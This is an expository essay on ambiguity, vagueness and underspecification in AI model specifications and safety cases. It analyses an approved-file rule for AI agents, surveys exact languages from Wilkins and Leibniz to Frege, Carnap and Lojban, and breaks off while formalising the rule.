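# Ambiguity in Specifications and Safety Cases for AI Systems

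## Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

A sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one distinct meaning. Each meaning that a competent reader could give it is a *reading*. Aristotle sorted ambiguities by their source when he studied bad arguments, and linguists have since developed tests for them. Ambiguity matters for artificial intelligence because most of the texts that govern AI systems are in ordinary language. These texts include the rules developers train their models on, the arguments that a system is safe, and the laws.

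The training rules are usually written in a *model specification*, a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target that OpenAI trains its models toward and evaluates them against. A "constitution" is the same kind of document. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One party writes it, and another decides whether to accept it. *Regulation* means the statutes and official rules that bind companies that build or use AI.

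A person who is unsure what a rule means can often ask its author, but training usually has no such step. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a copy of the model criticises answers against a written principle, and the model rewrites them. Then a *judge model*, a language model asked whether a response complies with a written rule, picks the better of two answers, and its picks become the training signal. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that a judge applying a rule like "minimize harm" may count only physical harm in one comparison and include emotional or reputational harm in the next. The model then learns from conflicting signals, even though the rule has not changed.

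Two people can agree to the same sentence in a safety argument and believe different things. In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) retell a case in which engineers had to shut off some pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could mean the mean over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had a choice. But the tank had large, fast waves, so the water could be dangerously high while the troughs kept dipping below 100 meters, and the pumps would keep running. Berry and his co-authors say they also missed the problem on first reading. They call this unconscious disambiguation, which happens when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one.

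Courts often have to interpret wording that can be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) cites *Smith v. United States*, in which the defendant had offered a gun in exchange for drugs. A statute set extra penalties for using a firearm in a drug crime, and the Supreme Court held in 1993 that he had "used" the gun.

OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own. That seems right, if only because an agent that acts on the wrong reading may finish before anyone checks its work.

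### Telling the kinds apart

The most useful test comes from Gillon (1990), in *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy*. A sentence is ambiguous if people can both truly affirm and truly deny it of the same state of affairs. In Gillon's example, a man called Ferrell has a glass of water every night before bed but never has alcohol. "Ferrell has a drink each night" is true if "drink" means any beverage and false if it means an alcoholic one. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a textbook chapter, gives a shorter version of the test, in which a speaker asserts and denies the same word in one sentence. An aged mother can say of her grown family, "They are not children any more, but they are still my children." Nobody can say that a woman is an aunt but isn't an aunt, because "aunt" has one meaning that covers both a mother's sisters and a father's.

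*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu et al., 2023) applies a related idea to whole sentences. It defines a sentence as ambiguous if a second sentence follows from it on one reading but not on another.

These tests detect ambiguity but not its source, which is easier to find by asking what edit would separate the readings. *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (2024) lists eleven types for English, but four of them cover most ambiguity problems in rules.

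*Lexical ambiguity* means that a word has more than one meaning, and swapping in a different word separates the readings ("beverage" for "drink").

*Structural ambiguity* means that the same words can be grouped in more than one way. No single word causes the ambiguity, and adding brackets separates the readings. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", an example from Berry and colleagues, the guns belong either to the police or to the rioters. They also discuss a requirement to raise an alert for any aircraft that is not friendly and has an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. A friendly aircraft four minutes away should set off the alert if "not friendly" goes only with the first condition after it, but not if it goes with both.

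*Scope ambiguity* arises when it is unclear which of two words such as "every", "some" or "not" governs the other. "A reviewer must approve every change" could require a single reviewer to approve all the changes, or only that each change have some reviewer. Two reviewers who split the work comply on the second reading but not on the first. To separate the readings, a writer has to spell out the order, as in "there is one reviewer who…" or "for each change there is…". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some linguists doubt such sentences have two readings, since the stricter one implies the looser one. Even if they are right, the practical question of whether the two reviewers complied remains.

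*Referential ambiguity* occurs when a pronoun or similar expression could refer to more than one thing. In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could mean the trucks or the roads, and replacing it with the intended noun removes the ambiguity.

A *vague* term, by contrast, has one meaning with borderline cases. LibreTexts quotes Gillon's example of the word "city", which clearly applies to Montreal, with about a million people, and clearly doesn't apply to Kingsville, Ontario, with under six thousand. For Red Deer, Alberta, with 58,145, there is no definite answer, and learning more about Red Deer won't produce one. If another fact would settle the matter, the problem is the reader's ignorance rather than vagueness. Poesio, in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, adopts the linguist Manfred Pinkal's distinction between vagueness and ambiguity. Someone trying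 to make an ambiguous expression precise has separate alternatives to choose from, while the options for a vague expression form a continuum.

*Underspecification* means that what a text says is clear but leaves a case undecided. Berry and colleagues borrow an example in which a client asks for a means of protecting a small group of people from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all meet the request, because it doesn't specify cost, size or location. ("Small group" is also vague.) If the undecided case is borderline for some word in the text, that word is vague. If no word in the text bears on the case and the author could add a clause deciding it either way without contradicting anything, the text is underspecified. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) found that ambiguity and underspecification also differ markedly in language models'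 activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, which is some evidence that the distinction is more than a convenience for linguists.

Some words, such as "harmful", are hard to classify. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) treats the word as both ambiguous and vague, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even emotional harm has borderline cases. The word is surely vague, but its ambiguity is less certain, because "harm" might be like "aunt", which has a single broad meaning that covers several sorts of case. Perhaps the best comparison is "dog", which can mean any member of the species or only a male. The linguists Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock showed in 1975 that the usual tests for ambiguity work badly on words like this, where one sense includes the other. "Using a firearm" seems to follow the same pattern,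 since it can mean using it as a weapon or using it in any way. A judge model that switches between a narrow and a broad sense of "harm" gives inconsistent verdicts whichever label is right, but the label affects how to fix the problem. An author can resolve an ambiguity by stating which sense is meant, while vagueness requires a threshold or a set of worked cases.

A neighbour of vagueness is *open texture*, the possibility that an unforeseen case arises which a term's existing use does not settle.

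### The approved file

Suppose a developer gives this rule to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools:

> An agent must not modify a file that a reviewer has approved without permission.

The phrase "without permission" can attach to either "modify" or "approved". On reading A, it attaches to "modify", so an agent needs permission to change a file that a reviewer has approved. On reading B, it attaches to "approved", so an agent must not change a file if the reviewer who approved it lacked permission to approve it.

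The two readings give different results in two cases. In the first, a reviewer with full authority approves a file, and an agent changes it without permission. This violates A but not B, because the approval was in order. In the second, a trainee reviewer approves a file without the authority to do so, and an agent with permission later changes it. This violates B but not A. Including the two remaining cases, all four combinations are as follows.

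| Reviewer had authority to approve | Agent has permission to modify | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies |
| Yes | No | Breaks the rule | Complies |
| No | Yes | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| No | No | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

The middle rows pass Gillon's test for ambiguity, since one auditor can truly report that the agent broke the rule and another can truly deny it. The readings agree in the top and bottom rows, so a developer who tests an agent only on those cases will not learn which reading it follows.

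Most people will probably choose A because B is an odd rule to want, but a company might want to freeze every improperly approved file until someone has investigated. Berry and colleagues describe a test from the software engineer Alan Davis, which is to show a sentence to ten people and see whether they interpret it differently. The test could miss B, because all ten might choose A. As Berry and colleagues note, an eleventh person could still find another interpretation.

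Moving "without permission" settles the grouping and leaves only reading A: "An agent must not, without permission, modify a file that a reviewer has approved." The sentence still leaves quite a lot open, for different reasons.

The word "permission" is lexically ambiguous. In computing, it also refers to the access settings that control which accounts can open or change a file. An agent whose account has write access has permission in this technical sense, even if no person ever authorised the change. The ambiguity could matter a great deal, because in the technical sense the rule prohibits almost nothing that the agent is able to do.

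"File" has a milder version of the problem, because it can mean a particular stored copy or the document itself. If an agent edits a copy of the file, it leaves the stored original alone but alters the document that the reviewer approved, and someone may then use the altered version. "This jacket" in "I like this jacket" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean one particular jacket or the type. Engineers will also disagree about whether an agent modifies a file by changing only who can open it, depending on whether they count the settings as part of the file or only the contents.

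The rule is underspecified about who can give permission. It might be the reviewer, the file's owner, the user who set the task or another agent, and the author could add any of these without contradicting the existing text. The rule is also underspecified about whether a reviewer's approval still applies after a permitted change to the file.

Whether permission can be implied is partly a gap of this kind, since the author could require written permission. If implied permission counts, the requirement is also vague. A user who asks the agent to correct a typo in a named file has surely permitted that change. A user who asks it to tidy up the whole folder has perhaps permitted it, and one who asks it to get the project working has permitted it less clearly. These cases differ by degree, and more facts about the request may not settle where permission stops.

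### Syntax, semantics and primitives

A *formal language* is a notation with exact rules, called its *syntax*, for which strings of symbols are well formed. A *formal semantics* adds exact rules for when a formula is true, given an interpretation of the language's *primitives*, the basic symbols that the notation does not define.

The aircraft requirement is small enough to show all three. Let N stand for "the aircraft is not friendly", U for "its mission is unknown" and E for "it could enter restricted airspace within five minutes". Write ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". In a notation whose syntax demands brackets around every pair, N ∧ U ∨ E is not a formula at all. The writer has to choose between these two:

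- (N ∧ U) ∨ E
- N ∧ (U ∨ E)

In the semantics, a formula with ∧ is true exactly when both of its parts are true, and a formula with ∨ is true exactly when at least one part is. For the friendly aircraft on a known mission, four minutes from restricted airspace, N and U are false and E is true. In the first formula, N ∧ U is false, but E is true, so the whole formula is true and the alert sounds. In the second, U ∨ E is true, but N is false, so the whole formula is false and no alert sounds. Poesio similarly describes the sense of an English sentence as what determines the circumstances in which it is true.

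To express scope, we need two more symbols, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". If A(r, c) means "reviewer r approves change c", then ∀c ∃r A(r, c) requires that each change have at least one reviewer who approves it. Reversing the order of the symbols gives ∃r ∀c A(r, c), which requires at least one reviewer who approves every change.

N, U, E and A are the primitives. The rules for ∧ and ∨ work the same way whatever N stands for, and people must supply an interpretation from outside the notation to connect N with actual aircraft. Two air bases with different lists of friendly aircraft could use the same formula, with the same brackets, and raise different alerts. In a formal version of the file rule, the obvious candidates for primitives are "modify", "approve" and "permission".

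## Languages built for exact science, from Wilkins to Lojban

Scholars were designing exact languages for science two centuries before logicians had symbols for "every" and "some". In seventeenth-century Europe, Latin was losing its place as scholars' shared language, and many writers agreed with the philosopher Francis Bacon that words lead people into "numberless empty controversies". Some of the schemes that followed did little more than number the words in a dictionary. The more ambitious inventors wanted words to match things so closely that confused ideas would be easy to spot.

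### Wilkins's tables

The best known of these inventors is John Wilkins, an English clergyman and a founder of the Royal Society. He complained mainly about lexical ambiguity, which he called "equivocalness". English "bill" could mean a weapon, a bird's beak or a written scroll, and Latin *malus* could mean an apple tree, evil or the mast of a ship. He also objected that languages give one thing many names. *An Essay Towards a Real Character* (Wilkins, 1668) repeats a report that Arabic has over a thousand words for a sword. Wilkins wanted names and things to correspond one to one.

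That plan needs a list of things, so Wilkins tried to write down everything people can talk about. He sorted the list into forty broad classes, or *genera*, such as Element, Stone, Tree, Fish, Beast, Space, Manners and Military Relation. Each genus divides into *differences*, usually six, and each difference into *species*, often nine. The tables hold about two thousand species.

A word in the language is an address in these tables. The first two letters give the genus, and Element is *De*. Next comes a consonant for the difference, from the series B, D, G, P, T, C, Z, S, N, which stands for the numbers one to nine. A vowel then gives the species, and the series begins α, a, e, i, o. The word for "flame" takes three steps:

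| Word so far | What the new letter adds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| De | Genus | Element |
| Deb | First difference | Fire |
| Debα | First species | Flame |

The fifth difference under Element covers things that appear in the sky, so *Detα* is a rainbow and *Deta* is a halo. Wilkins also gave each entry a written character, with a basic shape for the genus and small strokes at either end for the difference and species.

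The dictionary at the back of the *Essay* shows how the scheme handles a word like "box". The box tree is species 7 of difference 3 under Tree, which the rules turn into *Gogy*. The box that holds things is species 2 of difference 5 under Provisions, or *Sαta*. A box on the ear has no root word, so the dictionary paraphrases it as striking with a flat hand. Wilkins's language succeeds in keeping the three meanings distinct.

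Every name in Wilkins's language depends on a fixed classification of everything, which causes problems when the science changes. Calling a flame *Debα* classes fire as an element, which was common doctrine in 1668. Chemists no longer count fire as an element, but a speaker still can't name a flame without implying that it is one. The tables also list the whale as a fish, so its name begins with *Za*. Once zoologists decide that whales are mammals, someone has to rename the whale, and every earlier text that mentions one is out of date. A speaker could treat *Debα* as an arbitrary label, but then its only advantage over "flame" is that it has a single meaning.

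Some of the classification was arbitrary. Wilkins limited most genera to six differences for convenience, and he admitted putting some things where they are "because I knew not how to provide for them better". If a group of plants or animals had more than nine species, he added an L or an R to the word to make a second or third set of nine. The rules therefore provide for only 27 species in a group.

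A word's place in Wilkins's table also tells a reader less than it seems to. In *The Search for the Perfect Language*, Eco (1995) tries to use Wilkins's language to find out how a dog differs from a wolf. The dog, *Zitα*, is the first member of the first pair in the fifth difference of Beasts, and the wolf is the second. That locates both animals in the table, but it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. Words for neighbouring things are also easy to mix up. Wilkins himself printed *Gαde* (barley) where he apparently meant *Gαpe* (tulip). A misprint in English usually produces a non-word, but a misprint in one of Wilkins's plant names is likely to produce the name of another plant.

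Wilkins tried out his language on the Lord's Prayer and the Creed. Before he could use his tables to translate them, he had to decide what the English meant, and in two cases that meant deciding what a Christian ought to be saying. "I believe" could express religious faith, which he classed as a Habit, or acceptance of a claim on someone else's word, which he classed as a Spiritual Action. He chose faith because he thought it more proper for a creed. For "lead us not into temptation", the nearest entry was a word for trying or testing, but being tested isn't bad in itself, so he added a mark meaning "corruptive".

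The language also doesn't remove vagueness. *Tida* means only redness, but people can still disagree about whether a rust-coloured coat is *Tida*.

Wilkins admitted much of this. He wrote that such a language needs a theory that fits the nature of things, and that the accepted theory was almost certainly defective. He thought that finishing the work would take "a College and an Age" rather than one person. He had "very slender expectations" that nations would adopt the language, and they didn't. *John Wilkins' Essay (1668)*, a history of the work's reception, describes later attempts to improve the classification and the reasons it was eventually rejected. It also names the *Essay* as one source of inspiration for Roget's *Thesaurus*, which can list a word under several headings and so doesn't need a single correct place for it.

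### Leibniz's numbers

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and co-inventor of calculus, thought highly of Wilkins's language, which lets readers look up where a concept belongs. But he wanted a notation that would let them calculate with concepts, as they do with quantities in algebra, so that two people who disagreed could work out who was right. He called this notation a *universal characteristic*.

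Leibniz (1666), in *Dissertation on the Art of Combinations*, had already treated building complex concepts from simple ones as a problem in arithmetic. The method is to split a term's definition into parts, then split those parts, and continue until the remaining terms have no definition. Leibniz called the full list of these primitive terms the "alphabet of human thought". Every other concept would be a combination of primitives.

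About a dozen years later, Leibniz tried using numbers in place of the letters. As Eco recounts in *Characteristica and Calculus*, a section of the same book, Leibniz gave "animal" the number 2 and "rational" the number 3. Man is traditionally defined as a "rational animal", so the number for "man" is their product, 6. The only prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3, so factoring it shows exactly which simple concepts "man" contains.

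"All men are animals" then becomes a question of divisibility. A sentence of the form "All A are B" is true if B's number divides A's number without remainder:

- All men are animals: 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so the sentence is true.
- All men are rational: 6 ÷ 3 = 2, so it is true.
- All animals are men: 2 ÷ 6 is not a whole number, so it is false.

The method also handles simple arguments. If "animal" is 2, "man" is 6 and "learned" is 11, then "learned man" is 6 × 11, or 66. Since 2 divides 6 and 6 divides 66, 2 also divides 66, so every learned man is an animal. A person could check this without knowing what the words mean.

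The arithmetic breaks down with negation. Let "stone" be 5. Since 5 doesn't divide 6, the number for "man", "All men are stones" correctly comes out false. But this doesn't establish the stronger claim "No man is a stone". The number for "learned", 11, doesn't divide 6 either, yet some men are learned. Failure to divide shows only that the concept of man doesn't contain the other concept, whereas "No man is a stone" requires the two to exclude each other.

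Defining "No A is B" as the denial of "Some A are B" doesn't help. If "man" is 6, "learned" is 11 and "stone" is 5, this approach makes some men learned because 6 can be multiplied by the number of a further concept to give 66, which 11 divides. It also makes some men stones, because 6 × 5 = 30, which 5 divides. Since any whole number can be multiplied by any other, every sentence of the form "Some A are B" is true and every sentence of the form "No A is B" is false.

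Leibniz changed the scheme in April 1679 by giving each concept two numbers. One holds the factors that the concept includes, and the other holds the factors that it excludes. The two numbers must have no factor in common, or the concept would contradict itself. Leibniz's own examples use larger numbers, but small ones show how it works:

| Concept | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2 | 5 |
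| Rational | 3 | 7 |
| Man | 6 | 35 |
| Stone | 5 | 2 |
| Learned | 11 | 13 |

"All A are B" is now true if both of B's numbers divide the corresponding numbers for A. All men are animals, because 2 divides 6 and 5 divides 35. "No A is B" is true if one concept includes a factor that the other excludes. "Man" excludes 5 and "stone" includes it, so no man is a stone. Neither "man" nor "learned" includes a factor that the other excludes, so some men are learned, but "All men are learned" doesn't meet the first condition because 11 doesn't divide 6.

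Leibniz's translation of Aristotle's logic into arithmetic was a success. *Modern Interpretations of Ancient Logics* describes it as complete, and the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz used Leibniz's numbers in his own formal treatment of Aristotle in the twentieth century. The numbers had little influence before then because most of Leibniz's papers stayed unpublished until about 1900.

The arithmetic can't start until someone has chosen the numbers, and Leibniz never finished listing the simple concepts. He gave "animal" a prime number, as if it were simple, but people normally define an animal as a living body that can sense. If that definition is right, the number for "animal" should be the product of the numbers for its component concepts, and so should the number for "living body". Changing the number for "animal" means recalculating "man", "learned man" and everything else built from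 it, much as reclassifying the whale in Wilkins's language means renaming it.

There is also no test that shows a concept is primitive. If someone fails to define a term, it may only be that nobody has thought of the definition yet. Leibniz once estimated that a few selected men could finish the characteristic in five years. Elsewhere he doubted that human beings could analyse concepts all the way to the primitives, and in 1706 he told the Electress Sophia of Hanover that mankind was perhaps not mature enough for the project. (One proposal from 2026 is that AI readers complete the project.) In the meantime, he was willing to calculate with provisional primitives. That is a sensible way to study logic, but it can't settle a dispute between two people who analyse a concept differently, because they will each calculate correctly and get different answers.

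### Frege's quantifiers

Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician, published *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script") in 1879. He wanted to know whether arithmetic follows from logic alone, which required proofs with no gaps. In ordinary language, a writer could slip in an assumption without noticing, and readers could accept the step because it sounded obvious. In Frege's notation, a proof must state every assumption, and each step must follow by a listed rule.

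Unlike modern formulas, Frege's spread across the page in two dimensions, with branching lines for "if" and small strokes for "not". A dip in the line, with a letter in it, means "for every". Everything to the right of the dip falls within its scope, so a reader can see which part of the formula the "every" governs. Frege had no separate sign for "some", so he wrote it as "not every … not", since "some model is safe" is true exactly when it is false that every model is unsafe.

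The important step was to let one of these signs fall within the scope of another. Take the sentence "Everyone trusts some model". Let T(x, m) mean "person x trusts model m". In the modern symbols ∀ and ∃, its two readings are:

- ∀x ∃m T(x, m): for every person there is at least one model that the person trusts.
- ∃m ∀x T(x, m): there is at least one model that every person trusts.

The second formula is also the natural translation of "Some model is trusted by everyone". Suppose there are only two people, Ana and Ben, and only two models, M1 and M2. Ana trusts only M1, and Ben trusts only M2. The ∀x ∃m formula is true because each person trusts a model, even though they trust different ones. The ∃m ∀x formula requires a single model that both people trust. It is false because Ben doesn't trust M1 and Ana doesn't trust M2.

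Frege expressed "some" using "every" and "not". Written this way, the formulas become ∀x ¬∀m ¬T(x, m) and ¬∀m ¬∀x T(x, m), where ¬ means "not". They are harder to read but have the same truth conditions.

Leibniz's numbers couldn't express this difference. Aristotle's logic divides a sentence into a subject and a predicate, so "trusts some model" is a single predicate with a single number, which can't show what the "some" depends on. Mathematicians need the same distinction to say whether a single number works for every case or each case has its own, and several nineteenth-century proofs in analysis had gone wrong by confusing the two.

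Frege claimed less for his notation than his book's subtitle, "a formula language of pure thought", might suggest. In the preface he compares ordinary language to the eye and his notation to a microscope. The eye is much better for most purposes because it adapts to many circumstances, but it isn't sharp enough for certain scientific ones. He admired Leibniz's plan but thought it too big to carry out all at once. Arithmetic, geometry and chemistry already had good symbols, and Frege's would supply the logic to connect them.

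Frege did not try to list all concepts, and he deliberately left out anything that makes no difference to what follows from a sentence. "The Greeks defeated the Persians" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks" get the same formula. The notation doesn't distinguish "but" from "and" either, because the hint of surprise in "but" has no effect on a proof. Readers still had to learn the meanings of the basic signs from explanations in German. Frege accepted that this was unavoidable, since a writer can't define every sign using other signs, and he later said that such explanations depend on the reader's goodwill.

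Frege also kept out vagueness. *Begriffsschrift* briefly discusses the ancient puzzle of the heap. If taking one bean from a heap always leaves a heap, then by repeating the step we can prove that a single bean, or even none, is a heap. Frege replied that the argument fails because "heap" is indefinite, so for some collections "this is a heap" doesn't express anything that can be judged true or false. He later required every concept in his system to have a sharp boundary. "Prime number" already has one, but for "heap" someone must first choose a boundary, and the notation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

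In 1902, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that a later, larger version of the system led to a contradiction. The rules were exact enough for Russell to prove this, which shows that a theory can be unambiguous and still be wrong.

### Carnap's replacements and Neurath's boat

Rudolf Carnap attended Frege's lectures as a student and later joined the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to put philosophy on a scientific footing. He worried more about meaningless sentences than ambiguous ones. "Caesar is a prime number" breaks no rule of English grammar, but Carnap argued in 1932 that it is meaningless and that a well-designed language would have rules that exclude it. He thought much of metaphysics consisted of less obvious examples. Wilkins had hoped for something similar, promising in his dedication to expose religious errors hidden behind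 impressive phrases.

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap defined a language by two sets of rules, neither of which refers to what the symbols mean. Formation rules fix which strings of symbols are sentences, and transformation rules fix which sentences follow from which. He argued that many philosophical claims that seem to be about the world are really about such rules. For example, he rewrote "Five is not a thing, but a number", which seems to describe five itself, as "'Five' is not a thing-word, but a number-word", which describes where the word can go in a sentence.

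Carnap also gave up the search for the one correct language. Under his "principle of tolerance", anyone may adopt any rules, provided they state them clearly. This removes one of Wilkins's difficulties, because a writer only has to state a classification of everything, not find the true one. But it makes disagreements harder to settle, because two people can choose different rules and both comply with the principle. Rules about symbols alone also couldn't explain what makes a sentence true, and within a few years Carnap added a formal semantics based on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski.

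Carnap's later method, *explication*, is more modest and probably more useful. It replaces an inexact concept with an exact one for a particular purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap describes how zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, roughly an animal that lives in water, with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept was better for zoology because more general statements hold of the animals it covers, though the everyday one wasn't false. Similarly, scientists replaced "warm" with temperature for many purposes. Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can agree that a thermometer reads 19 degrees.

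Carnap judged a replacement by four standards. It should be similar to the old concept, though not necessarily very similar. It should have exact rules of use and be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three standards allow. He thought one could ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or better than a rival, but not whether it is correct, because the old concept is too inexact for there to be a correct answer.

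The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject. Someone puzzled by the everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and an exact substitute may help no more than a physiology textbook would help someone who wants to understand human feelings. The objection is strongest when people care about the everyday concept itself. Zoologists can do without the old concept of a fish, but a court that replaces "consent" with something easier to measure may no longer protect what the law was meant to protect.

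Otto Neurath, an Austrian sociologist and another member of the Circle, had made a more basic objection in 1932, before Carnap worked out the syntax or the idea of explication. Carnap was then looking for basic observation reports, called protocol sentences, on which to base the rest of science. Neurath replied that no such report could be free of imprecise everyday terms. A typical protocol, for him, records that Otto perceived a table in the room at a certain time. Neurath called terms like "Otto", "perceived" and "table" *Ballungen*, or clusters, which people use competently without having a precise analysis of them. Scientists can make some of these terms more precise, but they need the others to report any observations.

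Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they need the other planks to stand on while they do it. This is a serious objection to the plan for a perfectly clean language of observation, but a much weaker one to explication, which replaces one concept at a time. Explication still depends on everyday language at the start. Carnap said that the first step is to explain informally which concept one wants to replace, by giving examples and ruling out other senses. For example, a person explicating "salt" has to say whether they mean table salt or the much wider class that chemists call salts. If two readers understand that explanation differently, they will also disagree about whether the exact replacement is any good.

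### Loglan and Lojban

Formal languages like Frege's are for writing proofs, and people don't speak them. In 1955 the American sociologist James Cooke Brown began work on Loglan, a language with a logical grammar that people could speak. He wanted to test the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a person's language influences how they think. If it does, people who spoke a strictly logical language might think differently. When Brown claimed copyright and restricted changes to Loglan, a group of users left and built Lojban, whose reference grammar appeared in 1997.

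The defect that Lojban removes most thoroughly is structural ambiguity. *About Lojban*, an introduction by its community, gives the English example "I saw Jack inside the train", which leaves open whether the speaker or Jack was inside. A speaker of Lojban has to choose. The grammar is a set of exact rules, like those of a programming language, and a computer program that applies them to a text finds only one structure. Lojban does this partly with short words that act as spoken brackets. *Cmalu* means small, *nixli* means girl and *ckule* means school:

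- *cmalu nixli ckule* groups as (small girl) school, a school that has something to do with small girls.
- *cmalu nixli bo ckule* groups as small (girl school), a girls' school that is small.

Words in a Lojban phrase group from the left by default, but *bo* joins the words on either side of it first. The reference grammar analyses the phrase "pretty little girls' school" in the same way and lists forty ways to say it in Lojban.

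Lojban also borrows from Frege's logic. *About Lojban* compares "All engelangs have a goal" with "All auxlangs share a goal" (engelangs and auxlangs are two types of invented language). The English sentences have the same grammar, but "share" requires a single common goal and "have" doesn't. In Lojban, the structure of a sentence is supposed to show this difference. The logic has proved harder to settle than the grammar. After a five-year freeze on changes, the community revised how the language handles quantities, and *About Lojban* describes the meaning rules as only "inspired by" predicate logic, the system that grew out of Frege's. Newer languages such as Toaq are meant to connect sentences and formulas more strictly.

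A sentence with a unique grammatical structure doesn't necessarily have a unique meaning. The same introduction gives the example "The clendits larthed a scoll", a sentence of invented words in which any English speaker can find the subject and the object without knowing what happened. Similarly, a program can parse every Lojban sentence, but the parse doesn't determine what the sentence means.

Lojban's designers even left some meanings open on purpose. When a speaker puts two root words together, the result is a *tanru*, in which the first word modifies the second in some unstated way. *Gerku* means dog and *zdani* means house, so *gerku zdani* is a dog house. Under the grammar, this must be a type of house, but dogs might live there, it might be shaped like a dog, or someone might have built it with money from breeding dogs. English compounds such as "fire station" and "bus station" also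 leave the relation between their words unstated. Speakers rely on such compounds to talk about things that have no name yet.

Speakers can be more exact in two ways, but both require someone to decide how the dog and the house are related. The definition of *zdani* has a place for whoever the house is for, and *zdani be lo gerku* puts a dog in that place, which gives "house for a dog". Speakers can also combine the two roots into a single new word, *gerzda*, and record one definition for it in a dictionary.

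Lojban also lets speakers leave out tense, whereas English usually requires them to say whether an event is past or present. *About Lojban* argues that this is compatible with an exact grammar, because listeners know precisely what the speaker left vague. That seems right for tense and for empty places in a definition, where the gap has a fixed position. It seems less convincing for a tanru, since there is no list of the possible relations between a dog and a house. It is wrong for borderline cases, because a listener who hears *cmalu* knows that the thing is small but not how small something has to be to count as small.

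The Lojban community counts dozens of fluent speakers, who have used the language for songs, chat and translated literature. People can evidently learn an unambiguous grammar, which critics had doubted. Whether it changes how they think is still unknown. The community also concedes that context resolves most structural ambiguities in ordinary language, which is probably why so few people have felt the need for Lojban. Readers can't rely on context when they don't share it, as with rules written for strangers.

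### "Permission" in five notations

The rule from the previous section, that an agent must not, without permission, modify a file that a reviewer has approved, is a text of that kind. It also shows how much each project achieved, since each notation would help with the word "permission", which can mean authorisation or write access, but only after a person had decided which meaning was intended.

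| Project | What it would do with "permission" | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkins | Give authorisation and write access separate names | Where each belongs in the tables |
| Leibniz | Give it a pair of numbers, so that readers can calculate what follows from it | Which simpler concepts it contains |
| Frege | Use a symbol such as P(x, y), "x permits y", and fix its scope exactly | What P stands for |
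| Carnap | Replace it with something exact, such as a signed entry in a log | Whether the replacement suits the purpose |
| Lojban | Use *curmi*, with places for who permits, what they permit and under what conditions | Which acts count as permitting |

Only Carnap's method removes the borderline cases of implied permission, and it does so by changing the rule. A user who asks an agent to fix a typo in an approved file has permitted the change in the everyday sense. If permission now means a signed entry in a log, that user hasn't permitted anything, and an agent that fixes the typo breaks the rule. A company might well accept this to get a rule it can check automatically, but it should know that the new rule forbids some changes users have asked for.

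The lasting successes have been in removing structural ambiguity. Frege showed how to write "every" and "some" so that their order is always clear, and Lojban's designers showed that people can speak a language in which every sentence has only one grouping. Neither achievement required agreement about what exists or which concepts are simple. Wilkins and Leibniz also tried to fix the meanings of the basic terms, which required a complete account of the world that nobody had. Frege and Lojban's designers left most definitions to the people using the notation, while Carnap defined one concept at a time for a particular purpose. Whichever notation a developer chose for the file rule, somebody would still have to explain in ordinary language what counts as permission.

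## What a formal specification settles

Once people have agreed on what the basic terms mean, a formal language guarantees that every formula has only one grammatical structure and, in any given situation, only one truth value.

The rules for building formulas give each one a unique structure. In the notation for the aircraft alert, a formula is a basic symbol such as N, ¬ followed by a formula, or two formulas joined by a sign such as ∧ and enclosed in brackets. The brackets show which sign joins the two halves, so there is only one way to take the formula apart. The truth value is also unique, because the semantics determines it from the truth values of the parts. A reader starts with the basic symbols and works outwards, with only one possible result at each step.

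Two readers can still disagree if one makes a mistake or if they interpret a basic symbol differently. But if they disagree about the same formula under the same interpretation, at least one of them is wrong. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a 2025 seminar by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, the computer scientist Pamela Zave says she always wondered why people ask for formal models to be unambiguous, since "a well-formed formal model cannot be ambiguous".

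### The approved-file rule as two formulas

The rule "An agent must not modify a file that a reviewer has approved without permission" has two readings. "Without permission" applies to modifying the file in reading A and to approving it in reading B.

To write these readings in predicate logic we need one more sign. "P → Q" means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let *a* stand for any agent, *f* for any file and *r* for any reviewer. The primitives are:

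- Modifies(a, f): agent *a* modifies file *f*.
- Approved(r, f): reviewer *r* has approved file *f*.
- MayModify(a, f): agent *a* has permission to modify file *f*.
- MayApprove(r, f): reviewer *r* has permission to approve file *f*.

The two readings are then:

- Reading A: ∀a ∀f ∀r ((Approved(r, f) ∧ Modifies(a, f)) → MayModify(a, f))
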